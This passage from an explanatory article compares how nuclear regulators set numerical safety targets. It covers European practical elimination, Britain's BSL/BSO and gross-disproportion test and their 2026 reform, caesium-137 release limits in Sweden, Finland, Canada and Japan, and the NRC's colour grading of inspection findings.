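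A conventional PRA is even less useful for some cases, such as a burst reactor vessel. No safety system could cope with one, so the event tree would have no later branches to reduce the accident frequency. The designer has to rely on good steel, careful manufacture, leak detection and regular inspection. Engineers can calculate how likely a crack is to grow, but they cannot get a vessel failure rate from experience the way they can for pumps.

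### Whether a low frequency is enough

The Franco-German guidelines of 2000 state that meeting a general "cut-off" probability does not demonstrate practical elimination. WENRA's *Safety of new NPP designs* (2013) also says that a claim of practical elimination cannot rest solely on such a value. Even if an accident is very unlikely, WENRA expects the designer to add any reasonably practicable measure that would lower the risk further. The IAEA agrees that meeting a probabilistic target does not end the designer's obligations.

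The main argument for this position is that nobody can verify an estimate of one in 10 million, and an overlooked common cause could add more risk than everything in the calculation. According to the IAEA publication, INSAG itself wrote a report on PRA because it was concerned about exaggerated claims and misread results. An analyst can also meet a cut-off for individual accidents by splitting one accident into less frequent variants, a weakness it shares with Farmer's line.

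The argument for setting a number is that "extremely unlikely" means little without one. Two regulators could look at the same valves and reach opposite conclusions, and the Franco-German guidelines describe practical elimination as "a matter of judgement". Numbers have also remained in use. For the EPR, a French and German reactor design, EDF Energy's *Pre-Construction Safety Report* gives an internal target of about one in 100 million per reactor-year for certain sequences that could lead to early containment failure, as a guideline rather than a strict limit. WENRA lets analysts leave out earthquakes, floods and other external hazards below a preset frequency, as long as they justify the figure.

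In October 2008, WENRA's members asked their working group to look at numerical goals to complement the qualitative ones, but the objective they adopted for core melts doesn't include a frequency.

American practice gives frequencies a larger role. The NRC's safety goals have no category of accidents that a designer must practically eliminate, although the NRC also insists on defence in depth. The sharper difference arises when the estimated risk is low, because the NRC's backfit screen can then exclude a cheap improvement that WENRA would want in a new design if it were reasonably practicable.

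The European position is more convincing for violent accidents that could destroy the containment, because their frequencies depend on poorly understood physics. But a target for the total frequency is still useful. If a regulator or designer has set one for early or large releases, the IAEA says that all the sequences together must stay below it. An analyst therefore cannot meet the target by splitting an accident into many less frequent sequences, and the designer must still do the engineering work.

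### The Euratom directive and the Vienna Declaration

IAEA safety standards bind governments only in operations that the agency assists. The idea behind practical elimination has more legal force in the European Union, where a 2014 amendment to the Euratom directive on nuclear safety requires member states to make avoiding early and large releases an objective of their national rules. WENRA notes that Article 8a, which contains this requirement, is based on WENRA's objective for new reactors.

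The European objective applies in full to new plants and serves as a reference for timely and reasonably practicable improvements at existing ones. It contains neither a frequency nor the phrase "practical elimination", so each country still has to decide what proof to require. France had already done so in an order of February 2012. According to IRSN, the order requires proof that accidents with large releases that happen too fast for people to be protected are physically impossible or "extremely improbable with a high level of confidence".

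The Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety of 2015 extended the same objective for new plants beyond Europe. It is a political commitment rather than a treaty, so its effect depends on how governments act on it. In 2017, WENRA told its working group to examine safety improvements at existing plants that would help implement the declaration.

### National targets

The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, which serves a group of mostly industrialised countries, periodically surveys national practice. *Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp, 2026) reports the latest results. The table shows a selection of these results, expressed per reactor-year. LRF is the large release frequency.

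| Country | Core damage frequency | Release frequency |
|---|---|---|
| China | Existing 10⁻⁴, new 10⁻⁵ (objectives) | LRF: existing 10⁻⁵, new 10⁻⁶ (objectives) |
| Finland | 10⁻⁵ (existing: objective; new: limit) | LRF: 5 × 10⁻⁷ (existing: objective; new: limit) |
| France | New 10⁻⁵ (limit) | New: practical elimination, no number |
| Hungary | Existing 10⁻⁴, new 10⁻⁵ (limits) | LRF or LERF: existing 10⁻⁵, new 10⁻⁶ (limits) |
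| India | 10⁻⁶ (limit) | LERF: 10⁻⁷ (limit) |
| Japan | 10⁻⁴ (objective) | LRF: 10⁻⁶ (objective) |
| Switzerland | Existing 10⁻⁴ (limit), 10⁻⁵ (objective) | LERF: existing 10⁻⁶ (objective) |
| United States | 10⁻⁴ (objective) | LERF: 10⁻⁵ (objective) |

China, Hungary, South Korea, Romania and Slovenia use INSAG's two core damage figures. Regulators in Belgium, Germany, Spain and Sweden set no numerical criteria, although Swedish plant owners must choose their own.

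The table is a poor guide to which country is strictest. An operator whose plant exceeds a limit may be breaking a rule, while one whose plant exceeds an objective may only have to explain why or look for improvements. The calculations also cover different accidents. India's LERF limit counts only failures that begin inside the plant while it runs at full power. France has a second core damage figure of 10⁻⁶, stricter than the one in the table, but it leaves out hazards such as earthquakes and treats operation and shutdown separately. A plant could meet it and still exceed 10⁻⁵ when all hazards and operating states are added together.

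The release figures are even harder to compare. Some regulators define a large release by the amount of radioactivity that escapes, in becquerels, and others by whether people would have to move away for a long time. Definitions of "early" also differ. In Finland it means roughly the first four or five hours after the accident begins, while Czech plant owners count releases up to ten hours after the fuel is damaged. For identical plants, a release nine hours after fuel damage would therefore count as early in the Czech Republic but not in Finland.

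## Britain's numerical targets and the test of reasonable practicability, from 1988

British regulators avoid much of the trouble over defining "large" and "early" releases because they state most of their targets as doses to people or chances of death. They set two values for each target, and an operator whose plant falls between them has to show that any further improvement would cost too much for the safety it would add.

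### The Sizewell B inquiry and three regions of risk

Sir Frank Layfield led the public inquiry into Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in Suffolk. In his 1986 report, he asked the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, to publish guidelines on how much risk workers and the public should tolerate from nuclear power stations. HSE (1988) quotes his view that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk".

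According to Hansard (1988), the official record of Parliament, HSE published *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations* on 4 February 1988, and only 24 organisations and individuals had commented on it by late July. HSE issued a revised version in 1992.

HSE wanted to get away from the premise that things were either safe or not safe, according to *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks*. It divided risks into three regions:

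- An unacceptable risk is too high to allow in ordinary circumstances, whatever the benefits.
- A tolerable risk is one that people will live with for the sake of the benefits, provided the operator has reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable.
- A broadly acceptable risk is so low that regulators need not usually press for more.

In a later document, *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, HSE set the upper boundary for a member of the public at a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year and the lower boundary at 1 in a million. For workers, the upper boundary is 1 in 1,000. HSE drew on industry data for these figures. Someone who spent 70 years at the upper boundary for the public would have about a 1 in 140 chance of dying from the risk, so a "tolerable" risk can be fairly serious.

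### Two values for each target

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which now regulates British nuclear sites independently of HSE, converts these regions into numbers in its Safety Assessment Principles. Inspectors use the principles to judge a safety case, the written argument that every licensed operator must produce to show its plant is safe. The principles are guidance, and most of the numbers have no legal force.

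The upper value of each target is the basic safety level (BSL), which a new plant should meet. An old plant that exceeds a BSL can keep running only if its operator has no reasonably practicable way to reduce the risk in the short term and has a plan to reduce it later. Otherwise, ONR considers shutting the plant down.

The lower value is the basic safety objective (BSO). Once a plant meets it, inspectors stop asking for improvements because their time is better spent elsewhere. But the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 still requires the operator, like any employer, to protect workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable", with no exception for small risks. Inspectors are unlikely to enforce this duty below the BSO, although a court might still consider it after an accident.

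The table gives the main accident targets for people outside the site, taken from ONR's *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014). British regulators measure dose in millisieverts (mSv), and 10 mSv is 1 rem.

| Target | BSL | BSO |
|---|---|---|
| Dose from a design basis fault that starts more than once in 1,000 years | 1 mSv | 0.01 mSv |
| The same, once in 1,000 to once in 10,000 years | 10 mSv | 0.01 mSv |
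| The same, less than once in 10,000 years | 100 mSv | 0.01 mSv |
| One person's risk of death from accidents | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 1 million a year |
| All accidents that give someone 0.1–1 mSv | 1 a year | 1 in 100 years |
| 1–10 mSv | 1 in 10 years | 1 in 1,000 years |
| 10–100 mSv | 1 in 100 years | 1 in 10,000 years |
| 100–1,000 mSv | 1 in 1,000 years | 1 in 100,000 years |
| More than 1,000 mSv | 1 in 10,000 years | 1 in 1 million years |
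| Accidents that kill 100 or more people, on or off the site | 1 in 100,000 years | 1 in 10 million years |

The first three rows limit the dose from faults that the plant's safety systems should control, assuming those systems work. The other rows also cover accidents in which the systems fail.

In the dose bands, an accident with ten times the dose must be ten times rarer. Farmer's line was steeper than that for large releases, so the bands give less weight to big accidents than he wanted. The limit on accidents that kill 100 or more people partly offsets this, because it counts eventual cancer deaths as well as early deaths. At five cancer deaths per 100 person-sieverts, an accident that gives 0.2 mSv to each of 10 million people would cause 100 deaths.

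This last target also depends on how many people live in the region. Commissioner Bernthal complained that a reactor in Central Park could meet both of the NRC's health objectives. The British limit on accidents that kill 100 or more people would be much harder to meet there than with the same reactor in a remote place. The limit's weakness is that it has only one threshold, so an accident that kills 100 people counts the same as one that kills 10,000.

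ONR has no target for core damage frequency, though operators may use one of their own.

### An invented accident

Suppose a tube in a plant's steam generator bursts once in 200 years. Normally a valve closes and traps most of the radioactive water, and someone at the site fence receives 0.05 mSv. Because the fault occurs more than once in 1,000 years, the BSL for the dose is 1 mSv and the BSO is 0.01 mSv. The dose is well below the BSL but above the BSO.

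The valve fails to close 1 time in 50. Someone at the fence then receives 50 mSv, which happens once in 10,000 years. The target for the 10–100 mSv band covers all accidents at the facility, so the operator has to add the frequencies of the others in that band, which might come to 2 in 10,000 years. The total is then 3 in 10,000 years, which is three times the BSO and about a thirtieth of the BSL.

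The operator doesn't have to reach the BSO, but it must explain why it stops short. According to the UK government's *Ways of working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT*, operators usually do this by following established good practice. (ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", is the industry's everyday name for the legal test.) If similar plants have a second valve, the operator will need a good reason to leave it out. It could argue that its pipes are arranged differently, or that the work would give its staff a larger radiation dose than the valve would prevent. It could also compare the valve's cost with its benefit.

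### Gross disproportion

British courts have usually held that an employer must take a safety measure unless the money, time and trouble involved are grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 does not specify how large the disproportion must be. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) describes the usual practice for a proposed nuclear plant. Where the risk is at the Basic Safety Level (BSL), the operator can refuse a measure only if it costs ten times its benefit, but at the Basic Safety Objective (BSO) it can refuse any measure that costs more than its benefit.

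A second valve in the invented plant might cut the chance of failure from 1 in 50 to 1 in 500. Over 40 years, it would prevent an average of 0.0036 accidents. If each accident exposed the population to 50,000 person-rem and so caused 25 cancer deaths, the valve would prevent an average of 0.09 deaths. At £2 million per death prevented, which is close to the Treasury's figure, the benefit is £180,000.

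Suppose the valve costs £400,000. The operator could leave it out at a factor of 1 but would have to install it at a factor of 10. This plant is nearer the BSO than the BSL, so a factor of perhaps 3 seems reasonable. The operator would then have to spend up to £540,000, so it would have to install the valve.

At the NRC's price of $5,200 per person-rem, the same valve would be worth about $940,000, whether the plant was close to a safety goal or far below it. The British test is more demanding for riskier plants, which makes sense if people mind an extra risk more when they already bear a large one. But the multiplier doesn't make the British test stricter overall, since a factor of 4 raises £2 million per death to £8 million, which is not far from the roughly $10 million that the American price implies.

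The larger difference is that the NRC staff must show that a backfit is worthwhile before ordering it, whereas a British operator must look for improvements itself and justify each one it leaves out.

### The case against the test

In February 2025, the prime minister, Keir Starmer, announced a taskforce on nuclear regulation, and he later chose the economist John Fingleton to lead it. Its final report, in November, called for a "radical reset". Fingleton thought that Britain had become the most expensive country in the world to build nuclear projects, and that disproportionate safety decisions were one cause.

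Fingleton's main numerical example was the BSO for the dose that a member of the public receives from a plant in normal operation. ONR derived it by dividing a one in a million risk of death by a 5 percent risk per 1,000 mSv, which gives 0.02 mSv a year. The average person in Britain receives 2.6 mSv a year from all sources, 130 times as much. He considered this objective far too strict. He also pointed out that ONR's predecessor had lowered some dose objectives in 2006 because average doses in the industry had fallen, not because radiation looked any more dangerous.

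The comparison with everyday radiation is weaker than it looks. If risk is proportional to dose, 2.6 mSv carries a yearly risk of about 1.3 in 10,000, which is above HSE's boundary for an unacceptable risk to the public. Most of this radiation is also natural rather than imposed by an operator, so it is a poor guide to how much an operator should be allowed to add. The point about 2006 is stronger. If the objective falls whenever the industry does well, good performance makes the next plant more expensive without any new evidence of harm.

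Defenders of the BSOs say that they only mark the level at which inspectors stop asking questions. Fingleton answered that operators and regulators both treat them as targets. This is plausible, because an operator who wants quick approval has good reason to aim for that level. Fingleton made a similar complaint about good practice. Inspectors describe it as a starting point, but operators tend to treat it as compulsory, and it becomes more demanding as each new plant improves on the last.

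Two of his cases come from the British review of the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor. Some ONR inspectors objected to the position of its spent fuel pool, citing a 30-centimetre lifting limit at Sizewell B, which has a different design. One alternative would have needed a 230-metre ramp. ONR accepted the original layout after considerable delay and expense.

In the other case, the designers added expensive filters that reduced the dose by a ten-thousandth of the legal limit. If Fingleton means the public limit of 1 mSv a year, the filters cut a person's yearly risk of death by about 1 in 200 million. At £2 million per death prevented, they would have been worth only about £10,000 a year even if a million people had each benefited that much. He does not give their cost, but they would probably have failed the existing test, even with a factor of 10.

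In both cases people were not applying the legal test, so neither case shows that the test is too strict. This fits another of his findings, that operators mostly argue about practicability in words and seldom estimate costs. ONR has acknowledged that industry and regulators have sometimes read the test in ways that led to disproportionate results.

Fingleton also wanted to change the law. He thought the courts had been inconsistent about gross disproportion. Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, notes that the Supreme Court considered the question in 2011. Lord Mance called the phrase "an unjustified gloss on the statutory wording", and lawyers disagree about whether his remark is binding. Fingleton recommended that an operator should have to do only what was proportionate, given the hazard, its likelihood, the number of people at risk and the cost. He also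 wanted the government, rather than ONR, to decide what level of risk was tolerable, and to direct ONR to treat broadly acceptable risks as already low enough unless it had strong reasons not to. This would largely close the gap between where inspectors stop and where the legal duty ends.

The Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank, would go further and abolish the test. In *Britain invented nuclear power. Why did it forget how to build it?*, it claims that the test gave regulators no incentive to weigh safety against cost. The test does require that comparison, but the institute has a point about incentives, since a regulator is blamed for an accident but doesn't pay for a delay.

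### The changes of 2026

In *Building our nuclear nation*, published in March 2026, the UK government promised an independent expert panel on how the nuclear industry applies the three regions of risk. The panel was to report by June and was not to change HSE's boundaries, the legal dose limits or the assumption that risk is proportional to dose. The government also planned to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation by the end of the year, without reducing anyone's protection. It did not say it would follow Fingleton's recommendation to drop the word "grossly". It also promised to let ONR consider national security, climate and economic growth in its decisions, which is close to what Judge Williams had suggested for American regulators in 1987.

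ONR published a draft of new principles on 27 July. In its consultation document, ONR (2026) renamed the BSOs "regulatory focus levels", to make clear that they were not targets for operators, and raised several of them:

| Dose | 2014 BSO | 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Public, normal operation, per year | 0.02 mSv | 0.1 mSv |
| Site staff who do not work with radiation, per year | 0.1 mSv | 0.5 mSv |
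| Design basis fault, off site | 0.01 mSv | 0.1 mSv |
| Design basis fault, on site | 0.1 mSv | 0.5 mSv |

In the invented accident, the 0.05 mSv dose when the valve closes would now fall below the level at which inspectors stop. The 50 mSv accident would still be above that level, because ONR left the frequencies for the dose bands unchanged. It also kept the values for individual risk of death and for accidents that kill 100 people. The draft therefore relaxes the treatment of very small doses, which is roughly where Fingleton's criticism was strongest, but not the targets for severe accidents.

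The new public dose level, however, does not fit the rest of the framework. ONR's draft *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) still describes the focus level as the boundary of the broadly acceptable region, which for the public is a risk of one in a million a year. If risk is proportional to dose, 0.1 mSv a year carries five times that risk. ONR chose the figure by looking at doses around existing sites, at modern designs and at how accurately instruments can measure. The level therefore no longer rests on a judgement about acceptable risk, though it is a sensible way to decide what inspectors should spend time on.

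The draft also requires an operator to justify short periods of high risk explicitly, rather than rely only on averaging the risk over a longer time. The ACRS had worried about such periods in the United States.

In late July ONR was still waiting for the expert panel's findings and said it would revise the risk framework after receiving them. It planned to publish the final principles by the end of 2026. According to World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026), ONR's chief executive, Mike Finnerty, told the chancellor in September that the agency would be more agile in approving projects while remaining "unwavering on safety".

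Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex reject this kind of assurance. In Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026), they argue that the government plays down safety risks in its reforms and denies that any trade-off exists. They are right that a trade-off exists, at least for the legal test. If Parliament replaced gross disproportion with plain proportionality, the operator of the invented plant could leave out the £400,000 valve. That may be worthwhile if the money does more good elsewhere, but the people living nearby would bear a slightly higher risk.

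## Caesium-137 release limits in Finland, Japan and other countries, from 1991

Several countries indirectly limit how much land an accident would make unusable by limiting how much caesium-137 a plant may release. None of the British accident targets measures this harm. The usual limit is 100 terabecquerels (100 trillion radioactive decays per second), which is the activity of about 30 grams of the pure isotope. Finland adopted this limit in 1991, two years before the NRC gave up trying to define a large release.

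### Why regulators chose caesium

Caesium vaporises at the temperatures an overheated core usually reaches, then condenses into fine particles that the wind can carry a long way. Caesium-137 has a half-life of about 30 years, so about a tenth of it remains after a century. Iodine-131, which Farmer used for his limit line in 1967, has a half-life of eight days, and less than a thousandth of it remains after three months. Iodine therefore largely determines what people near a plant must do in the first days after an accident, while caesium determines when they can go home. *The Dynamics of Radio-Cesium in Soils and Mechanism of Cesium Uptake* reports that radioactive caesium contaminated a large area after Chernobyl and became a major source of contamination in the food chain.

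The total radioactivity of a release would be a much worse guide to the damage than the amount of caesium-137. Imanaka, Hayashi and Endo (2015), in *Comparison of the accident process, radioactivity release and ground contamination*, found that Fukushima released more radioactive noble gas than Chernobyl but severely contaminated a tenth as much land with caesium-137. Noble gases disperse in the air instead of settling on the ground.

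A limit stated in deaths can fail to cover this kind of damage. Suppose 10,000 people live on land where each would receive 1 rem in the first year. If they stay, their collective dose of 10,000 person-rem corresponds to about five fatal cancers. If the authorities move them out immediately, the calculated deaths fall almost to zero, but 10,000 people lose their homes. At Fukushima, radiation caused no immediate deaths, but Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority estimated that 150,000 people were still evacuees in 2013 and acknowledged that the evacuation itself had caused deaths. The NRC's health objectives do not cover such losses, a gap that American regulators debated after 2011. A limit on the becquerels released does not depend on whether people leave.

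### Sweden's filters and Finland's limit

The 100 TBq figure comes from a Swedish design requirement. Hellström (2024), in *Review of Probabilistic Acceptance Criteria and their Relation to Radiological Acceptance Criteria*, dates it to 1981, when Sweden required filtered vents on containments in response to Three Mile Island. The vents had to limit a release to 0.1 percent of the caesium-134 and caesium-137 in the core of an 1,800-megawatt (thermal) reactor like those at Barsebäck. For caesium-137, that is about 100 TBq. At Ringhals, another Swedish plant, the government asked for a risk assessment first. According to *Risk analyses of the Ringhals plants*, the government made vents and release limits a condition of the licence after the nuclear inspectorate had reviewed the results.

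Sweden's limit is a fixed amount, because it is expressed as a share of the Barsebäck core whichever reactor it applies to. A reactor producing 3,200 megawatts of heat contains nearly twice as much caesium as Barsebäck and must keep its release below about 0.06 percent of its own caesium. A fixed limit is sensible because a release of 100 TBq does the same damage to a farm downwind whatever the size of the reactor.

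Sweden's current rules for existing plants limit caesium-137 releases according to how often an event is expected. An event expected between once in 100 and once in 10,000 years may release up to 1 TBq, one expected between once in 10,000 and once in a million years up to 10 TBq, and anything rarer up to 100 TBq. These limits apply to each event separately. Plant owners set their own limit on the total frequency of large releases, and for releases above 100 TBq they initially chose one in 10 million per reactor-year.

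Finland set the same limit in law. The 1991 government resolution required large releases to be very unlikely, and the limit is now in section 22b of the *Nuclear Energy Decree* (1988). Under this section, a severe accident must not require large-scale protective measures or long-term restrictions on the use of extensive areas of land and water. Engineers can check compliance with the land-use requirement by calculating the caesium release and comparing it with the limit. The decree requires the chance of exceeding the limit to be "extremely small" but gives no frequency. A guide from the nuclear regulator says that the mean frequency of releases above the limit should be below 5 in 10 million a year.

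Finland is rewriting its nuclear legislation. In April 2026 the ministry published a plan for an environmental assessment, *Government Decree on Nuclear Facilities* (2026). Under the plan, the release provisions would move to a new decree if parliament passed a new Nuclear Energy Act. The plan describes the existing 100 TBq limit and does not propose a different one.

### Canada and Japan

Canada's two qualitative safety goals are almost word for word the NRC's of 1986, but its regulator turned them into limits on accidents and releases instead of limits on deaths. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's *Design of Reactor Facilities* (2023) sets a core damage limit of one in 100,000 per reactor-year and distinguishes two sizes of release:

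- A small release requires temporary evacuation or contains more than 1,000 TBq of iodine-131. The total frequency must be below one in 100,000 per reactor-year.
- A large release requires long-term relocation or contains more than 100 TBq of caesium-137. The total frequency must be below one in a million per reactor-year.

These requirements are for new water-cooled reactors. They apply to plants first licensed before 2014 only if the regulator has written them into the plant's licensing basis.

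In 2003, Japan's previous regulator drafted a goal of limiting the average risk of early death near a plant to about one in a million a year. The Nuclear Regulation Authority, which replaced it in September 2012, focused on releases. *実用発電用原子炉に係る新規制基準について* (2013), the Authority's overview of its new rules for power reactors, quotes official inquiries which found that the government had left precautions against severe accidents to plant owners and had no legal means of applying new standards to plants it had already approved. The new rules made these precautions compulsory, including at existing plants.

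Japan's regulator checks that a plant's emergency equipment would keep the caesium-137 release below 100 TBq in each of the assumed accidents that threaten the containment. This check does not consider how frequent those accidents are. Japan also has an objective for the frequency of releases above 100 TBq, which Hellström lists as one in a million per reactor-year.

| Country | Caesium-137 limit | Frequency of larger releases | Status |
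|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 100 TBq per event | No regulatory limit | Regulation for existing plants |
| Finland | 100 TBq | 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year | Amount in a decree, frequency in the regulator's guide |
| Canada | 100 TBq | 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year | Required for new plants |
| Japan | 100 TBq | 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year | Amount in a guide for reviewers, frequency an objective |

### What 100 terabecquerels would do to land

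A release of 100 TBq, spread evenly at 1 megabecquerel per square metre, would cover 100 square kilometres. Someone who spent the whole first year outdoors there would receive roughly 18 mSv from the caesium-137, about seven times the average annual dose in Britain from all sources.

Ibaraki Prefecture's *新規制基準の背景・考え方* (2025), a summary of the national government's reasons for the Japanese rules, puts the caesium-137 release from Fukushima at about 10,000 TBq. For Chernobyl, *Modelling the effective dose to a population from fallout* reports that 4,250 TBq, or 5 percent of the caesium-137 released, fell on Sweden, which implies a total release of 85,000 TBq.

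| | Caesium-137 | Multiple of the limit | Area at 1 megabecquerel per square metre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release at the limit | 100 TBq | 1 | 100 km² |
| Chernobyl fallout on Sweden | 4,250 TBq | 43 | 4,250 km² |
| Fukushima | 10,000 TBq | 100 | 10,000 km² |
| Chernobyl | 85,000 TBq | 850 | 85,000 km² |

Real fallout is never this even. The wind changes during a release, which lasted about ten days at Chernobyl, and rain washes particles out of the air where it falls. Heavy rain on 28 and 29 April 1986 deposited much of Sweden's share unevenly along the east coast between Stockholm and Umeå. *External Cesium-137 doses to humans from soil* describes the pattern within 100 kilometres of Chernobyl as highly irregular and reports unusually high levels as far away as Austria and Greece.

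A release at the 100 TBq limit could contaminate at most 100 square kilometres to 1 megabecquerel per square metre or more. Uneven fallout would make this area smaller but more heavily contaminated. For example, if rain deposited half of the release on 10 square kilometres and the rest spread over 5,000, the wet area would have 5 megabecquerels per square metre, which would take about 70 years to decay to 1. The remaining land would have only 0.01 megabecquerels per square metre.

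The Japanese government defends the limit by arguing that a release below 100 TBq is unlikely to force people near the plant into long-term evacuation, even counting the other radioactive substances released with the caesium. It also argues that if the Fukushima release had been a hundredth as large, radiation in most of the affected area would have been at or below 0.2 microsieverts an hour, or about 1.8 mSv over a year outdoors. This comparison depends on the weather in March 2011, when the wind carried much of the release out to sea. The limit keeps the lost area small, but some people could still lose their homes. In the rainstorm example, those living on the wettest 10 square kilometres would probably have to leave for a long time.

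Finnish work also supports reading the becquerel limit cautiously, as more useful for designing a plant than for deciding whether to evacuate people. The Finnish regulator, STUK (2022), took a release at the limit as its basic case and found that larger releases could mean decontaminating large areas and moving people away temporarily or permanently. It also found that ground contamination can exceed the levels that trigger protective action even where the expected doses do not justify that action. It therefore advised officials to rely on doses during an emergency if they can calculate them reliably.

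### How the limits changed plants

The clearest result of these limits is the filtered vent, a pipe that leads from the containment through a filter to the outside. Operators can open it after a core melt to relieve pressure. The filter catches most of the caesium particles but not noble gases.

Designers can use a fixed release limit to work out how good a filter has to be. A reactor producing 3,200 megawatts of heat might contain about 180,000 TBq of caesium-137. Suppose a melt drives half of it into the containment's atmosphere, and water sprays and settling remove nine-tenths of that, leaving 9,000 TBq. Releasing all of this through an unfiltered vent would be almost as large a release as Fukushima's. A filter that catches 99 percent would reduce it to 90 TBq, just inside the limit, but one that catches 98 percent would let out 180 TBq and exceed it. The result also depends on the sprays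 and settling. If they removed only eight-tenths of the caesium, even the 99 percent filter would let out 180 TBq.

Finnish rules also cover the period after the first few days. They define a safe state after a severe accident as one in which the containment pressure is so low that little would escape even through a leak. In Japan, the new rules led owners to install filtered vents and equipment for cooling the containment, flooding a molten core and preventing hydrogen explosions. It is hard to say how much of this is due to the numerical release limit, since the rules would have required similar equipment anyway, but the limit gives reviewers a way to reject equipment that is too weak.

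In Canada, applying the safety goals revealed practicable measures to prevent severe accidents and limit their effects, and owners have been adding these measures when they refurbish their plants.

The published PRA for Olkiluoto 3, a large Finnish reactor of a new design, gave a mean core damage frequency of 1.7 in a million per year, about a sixth of the Finnish limit of one in 100,000. It also put the frequency of large releases well below the limit of 5 in 10 million per year. The low release frequency owes much to the low core damage frequency. A plant that only just met the core damage limit would have to keep its release below 100 TBq in 19 out of 20 core damage accidents. At Olkiluoto 3's core damage frequency, the containment could fail to do so in more than a quarter of these accidents and the plant would still meet the release limit. The NRC's abandoned guideline had the same weakness.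 The decree's general requirements for severe accidents therefore matter more for plants with lower core damage frequencies.

### One isotope and one threshold

One objection is that caesium-137 cannot represent everything a reactor releases. A plant could stay well within its caesium limit and still cause an emergency, because iodine can matter more in the first days. The Finnish research institute VTT calculated that, in unfavourable weather, a release of 1,000 TBq of iodine-131 could require iodine tablets for children 20 kilometres away and sheltering or evacuation up to 3 kilometres away. Adding 100 TBq of caesium-137 did not increase the evacuation distance.

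To deal with this, Finland's decree also requires that an early release calling for measures to protect the public be extremely unlikely. In 2015 the regulator asked the owner of the Loviisa plant about accidents that would leave no time for such measures, pointing out that people need protection at doses far below those from a 100 TBq release. The owner had previously reported only the frequency of large releases, but now also calculates the frequency of early releases. Canada's small release limit has a similar purpose.

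Strontium-90 is another long-lived isotope that the limit does not cover. According to *Migration Behavior of 90Sr in the Soil–Plant System and Phytoremediation*, most of the strontium from Chernobyl and Fukushima was in fuel particles that fell close to the reactors, where caesium levels were also high. Leaving strontium out would seldom change the size of the area that people have to leave, though the particles slowly dissolve and the strontium can then move into vegetation. The assumption that strontium can be ignored is less reliable for reactors with different fuel, which might release a different mixture of isotopes. Canada's definition of a large release covers that case because it includes any release that forces long-term relocation, however little caesium it contains.

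The sharp threshold is a more serious weakness. If one plant has a release of 120 TBq once in a million years and another has a release of 10,000 TBq once in 2.5 million years, the first exceeds the Finnish frequency limit and the second meets it, although the second releases over 30 times as much caesium on average. Sweden's steps distinguish more finely between smaller releases, but they also stop at 100 TBq. A further limit for releases of 1,000 or 10,000 TBq would fix much of this, but analysts would have to estimate even smaller frequencies. The threshold also makes the result depend on when the analyst stops counting. At Loviisa, analysts generally follow small leaks for a week, so a leak that passed 100 TBq in the second week might not count.

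Operating experience cannot confirm that reactors meet even the existing frequency limits, just as it could not for the AEC's limits of 1973. Finland's five reactors would have to run for about 1.2 million years without a large release to show with 95 percent confidence that they meet theirs. This may be a good reason to keep the number out of the decree, since the regulator can then consider the estimate alongside the plant's design without treating it as proof.

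Regulators accept these drawbacks partly because a release limit, like the NRC's surrogates, can be checked without a Level 3 PRA. Canada also lets a designer skip the Level 2 PRA if the core damage frequency is already below the limit for large releases. This reasoning holds for the reactor core, which cannot cause a large release more often than it is damaged, but not for spent fuel stored outside the core.

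The Canadian regulator also warns that adding the risks from earthquakes and other external hazards to those from failures inside the plant can mislead, because analysts often estimate external hazards pessimistically. If the total exceeds a goal, it wants them to investigate that bias before drawing conclusions. This is reasonable but incomplete. Omitting or underestimating a hazard makes the total too low, and the warning doesn't call for checking totals that meet the goal.

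## Grading safety failings by core damage frequency, from 2000

Analysts calculate a plant's core damage frequency (CDF) on the assumption that its equipment is in normal working order. Inspectors sometimes find a pump that would not have started or a generator with a leaking gasket, and the NRC then has to decide how serious the failing is. Since 2000 it has done this mainly by estimating how much the failing added to the plant's CDF.

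### What the new system replaced

Before 2000 the NRC rated plants under the Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance (a licensee is the company that holds a plant's licence). The NRC's executive director for operations writes in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026) that critics thought the ratings were inconsistent, highly subjective and not transparent.

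In April 2000 the NRC replaced the programme with the Reactor Oversight Process, which the industry helped to design. According to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *The 25th Anniversary of the ROP and How Nuclear has Changed*, the NRC and the institute worked on it through two years of public meetings and then tested it at a group of plants.

The process uses performance indicators reported by owners, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns, and failings reported by inspectors, which the NRC calls findings. Each indicator or finding is rated green, white, yellow or red. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reactor Oversight Process*, the NRC set the boundary between green and white indicators at a level that 95 percent of reactors were already beating, and based the higher boundaries largely on risk. A white indicator therefore showed at first that a plant was doing worse than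 most others, not necessarily that it was dangerous.

### From a failing to a colour

The NRC's *Significance Determination Process* (2026), a chapter of its inspection manual, sets out how the staff grade a finding:

1. Inspectors identify a performance deficiency, meaning something the owner did badly that caused the problem. A broken pump is not a deficiency, but the poor maintenance procedure that led to the breakdown is.
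2. They decide whether the deficiency is more than minor. The owner still has to correct a minor one, but it gets no colour.
3. They work through a set of screening questions, which send the less important findings straight to Green.
4. For the remaining findings, a risk analyst usually estimates the increase in CDF or LERF.
5. A review panel chooses a preliminary colour. If it is above Green, the owner can respond in writing or at a public conference.
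6. The panel decides the final colour, which the owner can appeal.

| Colour | Added CDF per year | Added LERF per year |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Up to 1 in 1,000,000 | Up to 1 in 10,000,000 |
| White | Up to 1 in 100,000 | Up to 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Yellow | Up to 1 in 10,000 | Up to 1 in 100,000 |
| Red | Above 1 in 10,000 | Above 1 in 100,000 |

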